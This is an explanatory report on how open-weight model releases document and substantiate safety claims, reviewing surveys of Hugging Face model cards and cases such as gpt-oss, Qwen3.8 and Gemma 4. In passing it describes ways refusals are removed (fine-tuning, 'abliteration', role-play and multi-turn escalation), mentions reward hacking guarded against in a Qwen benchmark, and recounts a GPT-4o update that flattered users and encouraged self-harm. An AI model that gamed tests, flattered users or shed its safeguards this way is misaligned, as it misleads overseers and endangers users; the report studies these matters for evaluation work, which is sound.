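# How safety claims in open model release documentation are substantiated in practice

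## How open models are released and documented, and what counts as evidence of safety

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Users need only the weights and a little code to run the model on their own computers. Many developers publish little else, so users can test how a model behaves but cannot inspect what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

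Developers usually publish on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest hub, Hugging Face, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. It has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) by Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia has agreed to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion. The companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so if the sale goes through, it will control the hub's documentation rules while also publishing under them.

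### Why releasing a model differs from running a service

A company that runs a model as a service keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what a developer gives up by releasing the weights instead. The developer can ship filters with the model, but whoever runs it can leave them out. Users can also fine-tune the weights, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make this onerous. The developer also cannot centrally monitor who uses the copies, or for what.

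Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran as a service, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues report that the model has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this irreversibility as a general feature of open-weight releases.

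Altered copies of open models are easy to find. Hugging Face's list of trending models in late October 2026 included an "uncensored" version of the image generator Qwen-Image-2.1, with 2.18 million downloads. It also included a copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that had been "abliterated", a hobbyist term for editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests. DeepSeek had last updated the original eleven days before.

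A company can truthfully call a service safe because of the filters and staff around the model, but a safety claim about an open release has to hold for the model file itself when strangers use it. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

### The documents that come with a release

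Visitors to the hub first see the model card, which describes the model's uses, performance and limits. Larger developers often add a technical report, a long paper for researchers on how they built and tested the model. Some include their safety work in that paper, while others publish a separate safety report, of interest mainly to other safety researchers and regulators. Developers use these terms loosely. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss "model card" is a paper of about thirty pages that serves as both a technical report and a safety report, and the text on the model's hub page is a separate, much shorter document.

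Two further documents concern the user's conduct. The licence sets the legal terms for using, changing and passing on the model, and an acceptable use policy lists the uses that the developer forbids. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, insist on keeping both separate from the model card, because a card can inform people but cannot bind them, and a policy binds them only if it has some legal basis. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT grant everyone broad rights for any purpose, and Chae and colleagues argue that a list of forbidden uses published alongside such a licence conflicts with it and is often overridden by it. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models that neither the cards nor the licence terms mention, so people who download the models may never learn of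 it. Even an enforceable policy is weak evidence of safety, because it restricts the user and does not show what the model would do if, for example, the user ignored a ban on weapons work.

### How the model card took its present form

Model cards were originally proposed to reveal when a model performs worse for some groups of people than for others. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented in January 2019, responded to discoveries such as Joy Buolamwini's that commercial face recognition failed far more often on darker-skinned women. Users had learned of these errors only after the systems were in use. The paper proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model, in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses,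 ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It chiefly called for results broken down by group. Its sample card for a smile detector showed that the system wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people.

The model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed gave little space to safety in today's sense. Under ethical considerations, they asked developers to state what they had done to reduce risk, who might be harmed, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Developers who could not tell were to write that they had considered the matter and did not know. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results. They wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

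Hugging Face, where Mitchell later worked, built model cards into its website. According to its *Model Cards* documentation, the card is the README file in a model's repository, the folder that holds the model's files. The card begins with a header of structured metadata, which the website uses to sort and label models. The header can list the language, licence, training datasets, evaluation results, and the base model from which the developer made this one. Free text follows the header. None of the documented header fields is specifically for safety tests, though a developer could include a safety benchmark among the evaluation results. Developers can also add the tag "not-for-all-audiences", which shows visitors a warning they must click through to see the page.

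For the free text there is a template, and Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* explains how to fill it in. Four of its fields bear on safety:

- Out-of-Scope Use, for foreseeable misuse and what users ought not to do.
- Bias, Risks, and Limitations, for known or foreseeable problems.
- Recommendations, for what to do about those problems.
- Societal Impact Assessment, for how the developer tested the model for harms such as violence, privacy violations or sexual images of people who did not consent.

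Only the last of these deals specifically with tests of harm, and it is marked "optional". One of its suggested questions is "Is this model safe for kids to use? Why or why not?" In practice the rest is optional too. Hugging Face states in *Building a model card*, a lesson in its course for developers, that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that authors may leave sections out, though it recommends filling in as many as possible.

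The template also calls for expertise that many publishers lack. Its guidance assigns the "bias" and "risks" text to a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist who can analyse how technology and society interact over the long term. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model is unlikely to have access to one. When Hugging Face studied its users, the section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the sections that readers look at first, and writers found it the hardest to write. The audience is also very mixed. In its *Model Card Guidebook*, Hugging Face hopes that one document can serve developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and the people whom a model affects, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that practitioners and regulators get more from it than affected people do.

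Developers have so much choice over what to include in a model card that an empty section is hard to interpret. It may mean that nobody ran a test, that the results are in a technical report, or that the developer kept them private.

### What "safe" and "aligned" can mean

Developers use these words for at least four different properties, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most familiar safety claim is that the model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This claim describes the model's behaviour, which depends on how the user words the request and whether anyone has altered the weights.

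A model may instead be safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, so that even someone who got past its refusals could do little harm with it. A model can easily refuse without lacking the ability, or lack the ability without refusing. For example, a large model can decline to explain how to culture a pathogen and still contain the knowledge, while a small one may answer every such question and get it wrong. For an open-weight release, a lack of dangerous abilities ought to matter more, since users can remove refusals more easily than they can add missing abilities.

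"Aligned" often means that the developer trained the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. In this sense the word describes a process, and the result depends on what those people preferred. Often the preferences come from other models instead. Chae and colleagues point out that many open-weight models learn from the outputs or feedback of other models, and that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way, so users cannot tell where a model's tendency to refuse came from. The word also appears in the names of techniques. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse using a method called deliberative alignment, so "aligned" there means nearly the same as the first meaning.

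Under the last meaning, which is comparative, a developer may claim that a release adds little risk beyond that of the models people can already download. This can be true of a quite dangerous model if an equally dangerous one is already available to download. The claim also applies only as of a particular date, and it doesn't cover the combined risk of many releases, which can grow large even if each release adds only a little.

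In the gpt-oss paper, OpenAI argued for three of these separately. It measured refusals of disallowed content. It also tested for dangerous abilities and found that gpt-oss-120b, as released, stayed below the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cyber operations and AI self-improvement. OpenAI staff then fine-tuned copies of the model to be as harmful as they could make them in biology and cyber operations, and these copies also stayed below the threshold. Finally, they compared the biology results with those of other open models. On most tests, at least one of those models, unaltered, nearly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss. A reader could accept this comparison and still doubt that the fine-tuned copies stayed below the threshold.

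### Kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer releases a language model called Heron 2 and writes on its model card, "our model is safer than its predecessor". The model and all the figures that follow are invented.

If the card has nothing more on the subject, the claim is a *bare assertion*, and the reader can check only that the developer made it. Warnings can also be bare assertions. Chae and colleagues studied 500 cards and often found statements that a model may generate harmful content, with no information on how anyone had tested for it or when it happened.

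The developer might add, "We removed texts about pathogens from the training data and trained Heron 2 on 40,000 examples of refusals." This is a *described procedure*, an account of what the developer did to make the model safe that doesn't measure whether it worked. Removing hazardous material from training data is a respected method, but its reported results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and one that found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective. They could not compare the cases precisely because model cards often omit how much data the developers removed.

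A *reported score* comes next, such as "Heron 2 refuses 97% of harmful requests; Heron 1 refused 88%." This gives a result that favours the claim, but the reader does not know which requests the developer used, who or what judged whether an answer was a refusal, or whether both models took the same test under the same settings. Any of these could account for the difference of nine percentage points.

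The score becomes a *repeatable score* when the developer supplies enough of the method for someone else to run the same test, including the exact requests, the instructions given to the model beforehand, the settings for generating answers, the number of runs and the rule for judging them. Open weights help a great deal because an outsider can test the same file that the developer tested, whereas the operator of a hosted service can replace its model at any time. Mitchell and colleagues similarly asked for test data that third parties could obtain and an account of how developers had calculated the uncertainty in their results. In one of their sample cards, they ran two versions of a toxic-comment detector on the same openly available test set. A repeatable test can still be a poor one. Heron 2, for example, might reach 97% by also refusing harmless requests, such as one to explain how to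 sharpen a kitchen knife.

Two further questions apply to any test, however well documented. One is whether the tester modified the weights. Suppose the developer fine-tunes both Herons on a few hundred harmful questions with helpful answers and repeats the measurement. Heron 2 now refuses 4% of requests and Heron 1 refuses 3%. The claim still holds for the weights as released, but Heron 2's advantage nearly disappears for anyone willing to spend an afternoon fine-tuning them. This is a *modified-weights test*. In a milder *unguarded test*, the tester leaves the weights unchanged but removes the filters that a hosted service would add. If the developer also sells access to Heron 2, the reader needs to know whether the 97% came from the model alone or from the model with its filters.

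*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must account for malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A developer who tries one fine-tuning method and finds little harm has shown only that this method does little harm, and an attacker with better data might do more.

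The strength of the evidence also depends on who ran the test. Heron's developer chose the requests, and could have tried several sets and published the most flattering result. If a university laboratory writes its own requests and finds refusal rates of 91% and 89%, it has run an *outside test*, meaning one designed and run by a party other than the developer. Advice from outsiders is weaker evidence than an outside test, but stronger than the company's word alone. For gpt-oss, external experts commented on the method of adversarial training, and OpenAI listed which of their recommendations it had and had not adopted. The paper that reports this advice also has a section on evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) by external safety experts in biology and chemistry. That work counts as outside testing to the extent that the experts designed and ran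 it themselves. An outside test is not necessarily well documented, however. If the laboratory keeps its requests secret so that developers cannot train on them, nobody else can repeat its test.

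## What surveys of model hubs find about safety documentation

Researchers surveying Hugging Face model cards since 2022 have found that anywhere from 0.3% to 75% of cards contain something on safety or ethics. Most of that spread comes from which models they chose and what they counted. They rarely checked what evidence supported a safety claim. Usually they recorded whether a section existed, a topic came up or certain words appeared, so an unsupported claim and a repeatable score could be counted the same way.

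### The first surveys, 2022 to 2024

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of the 74,970 models hosted there, 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Model card authors name their sections as they like, so Liang and colleagues used software that searched headings and text for keywords to sort the sections into seven topics. None of the topics was safety. The closest was Limitations, which authors had filled in on 17.4% of cards, compared with 74.3% for Training. They had filled in Evaluation, where a safety test might also appear, on 15.4%. After allowing for differences between types of model, the researchers also found that the share of cards with a Limitations section fell by nearly 0.3 percentage points a week.

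They then grouped the sentences in these sections by theme. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of the filled-in Limitations sections contained a disclaimer. One author warned readers not to use a model as a clinical diagnostic tool, and another made third parties responsible for reducing the risks of their own use. Such disclaimers may be prudent, but they only assert who is responsible and don't describe how the model behaves.

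Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards of about 600 words each for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week. They then compared the change in downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they had not edited. Downloads of the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% in its comparison group. Downloads of the second batch rose by 29%, while its comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving held back the first batch, but the second batch's three weeks also included Thanksgiving. The trial is weak evidence that publishers gain users by writing fuller cards, and it did not test safety sections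 separately.

A stricter count from the same year produced a much lower figure. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, drew 378 cards at random from the 21,902 that had any content in July 2022. Two of them sorted the sections by hand, using the headings of the original model card proposal and a few of their own. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. Headings often had no text beneath them, including the intended use heading in 31% of cards. One model without an ethics section generates tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president. The study counted sections, so it would probably have missed a warning within a general description.

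Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, came closest to examining how claims are substantiated. They checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions, taking 50 of the documents from Hugging Face and the rest from companies and the code-sharing site GitHub. Some discussion of bias or ethics appeared in 35% of the documents, but fewer than 10% described what the developer had done about an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave a measurement. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed bias or ethics, the lowest rate of any source.

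Two company cards in the sample counted equally as discussing ethics, although one gave much less detail than the other. In the less detailed card, the developer wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, but did not say whether this had worked. In the other, the software company Salesforce described the steps it had taken against misuse of its text generator CTRL and reported that outside organisations had evaluated the model before release.

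Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well each document covered its subject, but their raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether a topic was present. They also told raters not to open linked papers unless the card made clear what was in them. This instruction matters a great deal for Hugging Face, where 44% of the sampled cards did little more than name the paper that the model implemented. Even if that paper reported careful tests, the card would still have scored "no". Low figures in these surveys therefore show only that evidence is missing from the card.

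Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, provide the best measure of how often keyword searches return false matches. They searched 1,869 cards from the hub's 2,000 most-downloaded models for words related to ethics, and 656 cards matched. They read a random 243 of the matches and found that 88, or 36.2%, had nothing to do with ethics. Many of these errors came from "disclaimer", which often introduced a notice that Hugging Face staff had written the card, and others came from "private", as in "private dataset". If the same error rate holds for all 656 matches, about 420 of the cards searched (22%) concern ethics, compared with 35% by the raw count.

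Gao and colleagues studied 265 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub in detail. Developers mostly described how a model might misbehave and which uses they wanted to rule out. They kept these descriptions short and seldom suggested concrete steps users could take to address the risk.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) reviewed the surveys by Bhat and Gao and a third by Pepe and colleagues, which examined what cards declare about datasets, bias and licences. They then read ten cards, five that the earlier researchers had praised and five from models trending in early 2025. Six of the ten included an assessment of the risks of using the model, but only one explained what the developer had done to make it more robust or less harmful. Ten cards are too few to estimate a rate for the hub, but the larger surveys also found that warnings were more common than remedies.

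### The 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026

Chae and colleagues presented the newest survey at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They examined the cards, licences and acceptable use policies of the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026.

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
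| "Safety-specific fields" | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The third row may overstate how many cards have a safety-specific field. Chae and colleagues do not explain how they identified such a field. They say they searched for safety content by keyword, so the 376 are probably the cards that contained at least one word on their list.

The keyword list is based on a generative AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It has twelve risk categories, each with its own keywords, some of which are word stems that match any ending. Information security matched the most models (288), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (256) and harmful bias (183).

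Documentation for about half of the most popular open models matched the CBRN word list, but the list is too broad to show that the documentation covers weapons of mass destruction. Alongside "weapon" and "nuclear", it includes any word beginning with "danger" or "capabilit", so a developer who praised a model's capabilities counted as having addressed CBRN risk. The word "capabilities" also appears on the list for information security but in no other category, and these two categories had the highest totals. Ordinary claims about performance may account for much of both totals.

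Suppose a developer's model card includes this disclaimer: "The model has broad capabilities but may show bias or produce dangerous content, and users are responsible for checking its output." Three of these words are on the search list, so the search would credit the card with safety information in four categories: CBRN, information security, harmful bias, and dangerous or hateful content. It would do so even though the developer has reported no test and described no precaution. Now suppose another developer's card says, "We sent the model 400 requests for help with crimes, and it complied with 12." This sentence reports a test result, but the search would credit the card with no safety information because none of the words are on the list.

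Chae and colleagues criticise untested warnings, but the totals should not be used as a measure of disclosure. The figure of 256 is only the number of cards containing certain words.

The same counts are more informative for comparing developers. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the listed words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models mostly contained few. Chae and colleagues also converted the text of each card into a list of numbers and plotted the cards so that similar texts would lie close together. The cards formed several distinct groups that corresponded to developers. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety words a card contained. Each company seems to have its own way of writing cards, which it applies to popular and obscure models alike. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand is not driving documentation, and they propose a standard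 safety card.

Whether a model has an acceptable use policy also depends on its developer. Every model with a policy also had an explicit licence, and the policy was usually part of a custom licence such as Meta's for Llama. Permissive licences, which covered 61.4% of the 500 models, generally did not include a policy.

### One hundred cards rated for depth

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on eleven topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and its performance scores. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% on bias and fairness.

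The 65% figure is the share of cards that included safety evaluation. The paper's main text makes this clear by giving the figure in a sentence about topics that receive superficial treatment "even when present", and developers often mentioned safety evaluation without giving specifics. The figure could be misread as the share of cards without safety evaluation, because a caption describes safety-critical topics as often falling below 50% and the conclusion lists safety evaluation among the poorly documented topics. Of the topics for which the main text gives a figure, only interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) falls below half, at about 20%.

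A disclaimer should earn no more than the middle mark on this scale, which makes the scale a better measure than a word count. However, Mamirov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 100 cards or who rated them, so it is unclear how well the 65% represents the hub. They also found 947 different section names across the documents they analysed. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so software that relies on headings will miss a lot of information.

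In a second exercise, they built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation, including technical reports and blog posts, and has three language models vote on how complete it is. The system scored 50 models, some of which are available only as services. The models lost the most points on tests for deceptive behaviour (148 of 200), followed by hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact (124 of 200), and child safety (116 of 200). Scores again varied by company, with xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at about 80% and smaller providers between 40% and 65%. Looking beyond the model card is fairer to developers who publish their tests elsewhere. However, the voting models judged only whether a passage was specific, so a specific account of a bad test would score well.

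### Why the figures differ so much

The main results look like this side by side:

| Survey | Documents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 cards at random, 2022 | A section on ethical considerations, identified by hand | 0.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 cards, 2022 | A Limitations section, identified by keywords | 17.4% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents, 50 from Hugging Face, 2022 | Any discussion of bias or ethics, judged by hand | 35% |
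| Gao and colleagues | 1,869 cards of popular models, 2023 | Words related to ethics | 35%, or about 22% after correction |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Safety evaluation, at least mentioned | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, 2026 | "Safety-specific fields", probably keywords | 75.2% |

No two surveys combined the same kind of sample with the same measure, so the higher shares in later surveys don't show progress. The same applies to the increase in models with any card at all, from 43% in 2022 to 99.6% in 2026. The 2022 figure covers the whole hub, while the 2026 figure covers only its most popular models, which mostly had cards already.

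Sampling only the most downloaded models can more than double a survey's result. Liang and colleagues applied one method to three groups and found Limitations sections on 17.4% of all model cards, 22.1% of cards for the 1,000 most downloaded models and 39% of cards for the top 100. A sample chosen by downloads describes what users are likely to see, whereas a random sample describes what publishers do, because it consists largely of models that hardly anyone uses.

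The best estimate of how much it matters to read the matches instead of accepting them all comes from the correction to Gao and colleagues' count, which removes more than a third of the total. The strictness of the question matters even more. In Bhat and colleagues' documents, the share was 35% when the question was whether the developer discussed ethics, but under 10% when it was whether the developer had measured anything.

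Repeated text also distorts the totals. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, but two automatic training tools had written 542 of those sections, so the total mostly reflects how those tools were designed. Gao and colleagues noticed that many projects shared identical passages on ethics, so they grouped near-identical texts and read one from each group. Chae and colleagues counted every model separately, although Qwen models made up 96 of their 500. If Alibaba mentioned its Qwen usage policy on those 96 cards, the share of popular models with a policy would rise from 21% to 40%, even though only one developer would have changed its behaviour.

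Bhat and colleagues' "under 10%" is the most relevant figure for how often a card backs up a claim, but it is old and concerns ethics, chiefly bias, more than refusals or dangerous abilities. The larger figures from 2025 and 2026 show that developers of popular models now usually mention safety somewhere.

### Whether popular models are better documented

Chae and colleagues' finding that downloads don't predict documentation seems to contradict several other studies. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the 1,000 most popular models in their data with the 1,000 least popular and found the first group clearly better documented. They scored each model card by how many of five sections GPT-4 found in it (description, limitations, instructions for use, training and evaluation). The least popular group still came from the hub's 15,000 most popular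 models, all with more than 50 downloads a month.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a difference in the same direction among 66,909 models in February 2026. The median card had 451 words in the top tenth by downloads and 234 in the bottom 80%. This effect is small by the usual statistical standard, so many unpopular models have longer cards than popular ones. The difference is much larger for dataset documentation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 86.0% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had every recommended section completed, compared with only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

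Much of the disagreement comes from how far down the popularity ranking each study went. Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with one another, since even the model ranked 500th is exceptionally popular on a hub that then hosted more than 2.6 million. Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between the top 100 models and those ranked 101 to 370. The studies that found a clear link with popularity included models ranked much lower, whose authors have less reason to write documentation.

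This does not explain everything, since Liang and colleagues did find more Limitations sections in the top 100 than in the top 1,000. The mix of developers may account for that. In 2026, Qwen models, which have sparse cards, made up nearly a fifth of the top 500, which would weaken any link between documentation and downloads.

The studies also measured different things. Chae and colleagues counted safety words. Jones and colleagues examined five sections, of which only the one on limitations is likely to deal with safety. Wu and colleagues measured features such as length, code examples and links to papers, but a card can be long because it explains installation thoroughly. When Lang Oreamuno and colleagues split their random sample in half by downloads, the sections that differed between the halves included intended use, training data and evaluation data, and most of the differences were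 moderate. Wu and colleagues also searched 18 popular cards for text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and found some in 12 of them. They did not search unpopular cards for such text, so the result cannot show whether popularity makes a difference. The evidence supports a link between popularity and fuller documentation across the hub, but there is much less evidence of a link between popularity and safety documentation.

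It is also unclear whether documentation causes popularity. A well-known laboratory has both an audience and staff to write its model cards, so popularity and documentation would be correlated even if no user read the cards. Wu and colleagues' results may reflect the publisher's influence. They trained software to tell popular models from unpopular ones by their documentation, files and metadata. Its accuracy dropped more when they applied it to a different kind of publisher, such as universities instead of companies, than to a different kind of task, such as images instead of language. They suggest that release habits differ more between institutions than between technical fields.

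Users seldom ask about safety on the hub. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussion threads from the pages of 38 models. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, documentation in 72, and bias and content moderation in 4. The researchers excluded models whose threads were mostly political or otherwise non-technical, which probably lowered the last number. Still, developers who read these threads to decide what to add to a model card will find many requests for working code and hardly any for test results on harm.

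## What developers offer in support of the words "safe" and "aligned"

Chae and colleagues found many safety words in Google's model documentation and few in most of Alibaba's, but word counts don't show what evidence either company gives. Alibaba makes no safety claim on the recent card for its flagship open model. Recent published accounts of Google's Gemma 4 describe precautions, and Google has released a separate image-screening model, along with its scores.

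### Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first open-weight model from "Max", the top class in its Qwen range. Qwen, the company's model team, does not call the model safe or aligned on the model card, which has no safety score or warning. The card lists the training stages only as "Pre-training & Post-training". Developers usually teach a model to refuse during post-training, but the team does not describe what it did in that stage.

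The team documented the model's abilities much more thoroughly. It reports results on 31 benchmarks, mostly for coding, office work and research, and adds 20 notes on how it got them. For PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research, the team names the model that judged the answers and says it did three runs with a limit of twelve hours each. The benchmark closest to safety is HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. Good answers may spare users some harm, but they don't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

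One of the notes does concern how the model might misbehave. In a test of building a code library from a description, Alibaba blocked commands that would have let a model download the finished library. It did this "to prevent reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The card gives no figure for how often the model tries such shortcuts, which anyone who plans to let it work unsupervised on a computer would want to know.

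Alibaba may still have run safety tests, and the card links to a blog post for more detail. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says there was no technical report at the time of release and lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The card makes no safety claim that could mislead users, but it also doesn't help them judge the risk.

The card also makes it hard to tell which model the scores belong to. The results column is labelled Qwen3.8-Max, the name of Alibaba's hosted version, which adds features such as image input and built-in tools to the downloadable model. But the hub page lists one of these scores, 43.6 on the exam-style benchmark HLE, as a result for the downloadable model. If Alibaba reported a safety score this way, readers could not be sure it described the model they were downloading.

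Alibaba has since kept its next flagship closed, as *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported in November. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced the open Qwen 4 models on Hugging Face on 4 December. One of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Qwen's page for the model.

Google published its Gemma 4 family on 2 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment of Google's public summary for the model. The safety section of Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, begins by describing what the models "undergo" as "rigorous". Nvidia, which offers Gemma 4 31B on its developer site, says more specifically that the training data "was filtered for CSAM [child sexual abuse material], sensitive data, quality, and safety". On the same page, it lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed".

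Nvidia's sentence about filtering only describes a procedure. For benchmark results, Nvidia refers readers to Google's model card, which links to a technical report. A reader may therefore need three documents from two companies to find out what evidence supports the sentence.

### Why filtering the data may not remove the knowledge

Developers filter training data by scoring each document with software and discarding those that look harmful. They have good reason to do this early, because knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training, as Casper and colleagues point out. But a developer who says only that the data was filtered for "safety" leaves out what the filter was meant to remove, how much it missed and what harmful knowledge remains in the finished model.

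How long the protection from filtering training data lasts depends heavily on what is removed. From the studies they reviewed, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but removing a narrow scientific topic, or removing toxic text to change how the model behaves, does not. "Safety" could refer to any of these. Developers should remove child sexual abuse material in any case, but doing so is not evidence about whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent.

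A very accurate filter can also leave enough harmful material for the model to learn from. If a training collection contains a million pages that would help someone make a pathogen and the filter removes 99% of them, the model still sees 10,000. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. So the same filter might work for the smallest model in a family and fail for the largest. A filter that recognises a dangerous recipe in English may also miss it in Tamil, and Nvidia says Gemma 4's data covers more than 140 languages.

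Stricter filtering has drawbacks, so developers have to compromise. Casper and colleagues describe one method that took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model but discarded many harmless documents. In computer security, much of what helps an attacker also helps a defender, and it is unclear whether filtering can separate the two. Developers may also not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run, when correcting the mistake could mean starting again. They would then have a strong reason to release the model anyway, and could still truthfully say that they filtered the data.

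A developer could check its filter by training one small model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing how well they answer questions about the subjects it tried to remove. It could also put such questions to the finished model. Readers would learn much more from either test than from the word "filtered".

### Why training on refusals may not produce refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by collecting harmful requests, pairing each with a suitable refusal, and training the model to reproduce those refusals. This is called supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from examples of the correct response.

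Developers may report how many safety examples they used to train a model, but readers can learn little from that number. If a developer reports 40,000 examples of refusals, for instance, these could cover 40,000 different requests or 200 requests, each reworded 200 times. The second set would cover far fewer kinds of harm.

The model may also learn to refuse particular words rather than dangerous requests. If the word "poison" appears mostly in requests that the examples refuse, the model can do well in training by refusing whenever it sees that word. It might then refuse to say which houseplants poison cats, yet answer a dangerous question that avoids the word. Chae and colleagues name presenting a request as role-play and escalating from harmless questions over several messages as realistic ways to get around a model's training. A set of plain, single-message requests gives the model no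 practice with either.

Later training can weaken the safe behaviour a model learned earlier. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on harmless material brought out harmful behaviour. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then trains it to code better needs to test the finished model, because earlier results may no longer apply.

### Preference training and what "aligned" reports

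What a model learns from preference training depends on the pairs of answers the developer uses. If none of the pairs involves a harmful request, the training does not directly teach the model when to refuse.

Even a set that includes harmful requests can have the opposite of the intended effect. One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)/\pi(b)}{\pi_0(a)/\pi_0(b)}\right)$$

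Here $a$ is the preferred answer and $b$ the rejected one. The model gives them probabilities $\pi_0(a)$ and $\pi_0(b)$ before training, and $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$ after it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The formula uses only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so training counts as successful whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely.

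Training a model on pairs of better and worse responses can improve the training measure, the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, while making the model comply with harmful requests more often. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a kind refusal 30% of the time and a curt refusal 20% of the time, and complies the other 50%. The developer marks the kind refusal as better. After training, the model gives the kind refusal 20% of the time and the curt one 2%. The ratio has risen from 1.5 to 10, but the model now complies 78% of the time. Developers can choose pairs that make this less likely, but they can find out whether it happened only by measuring how often the trained model refuses.

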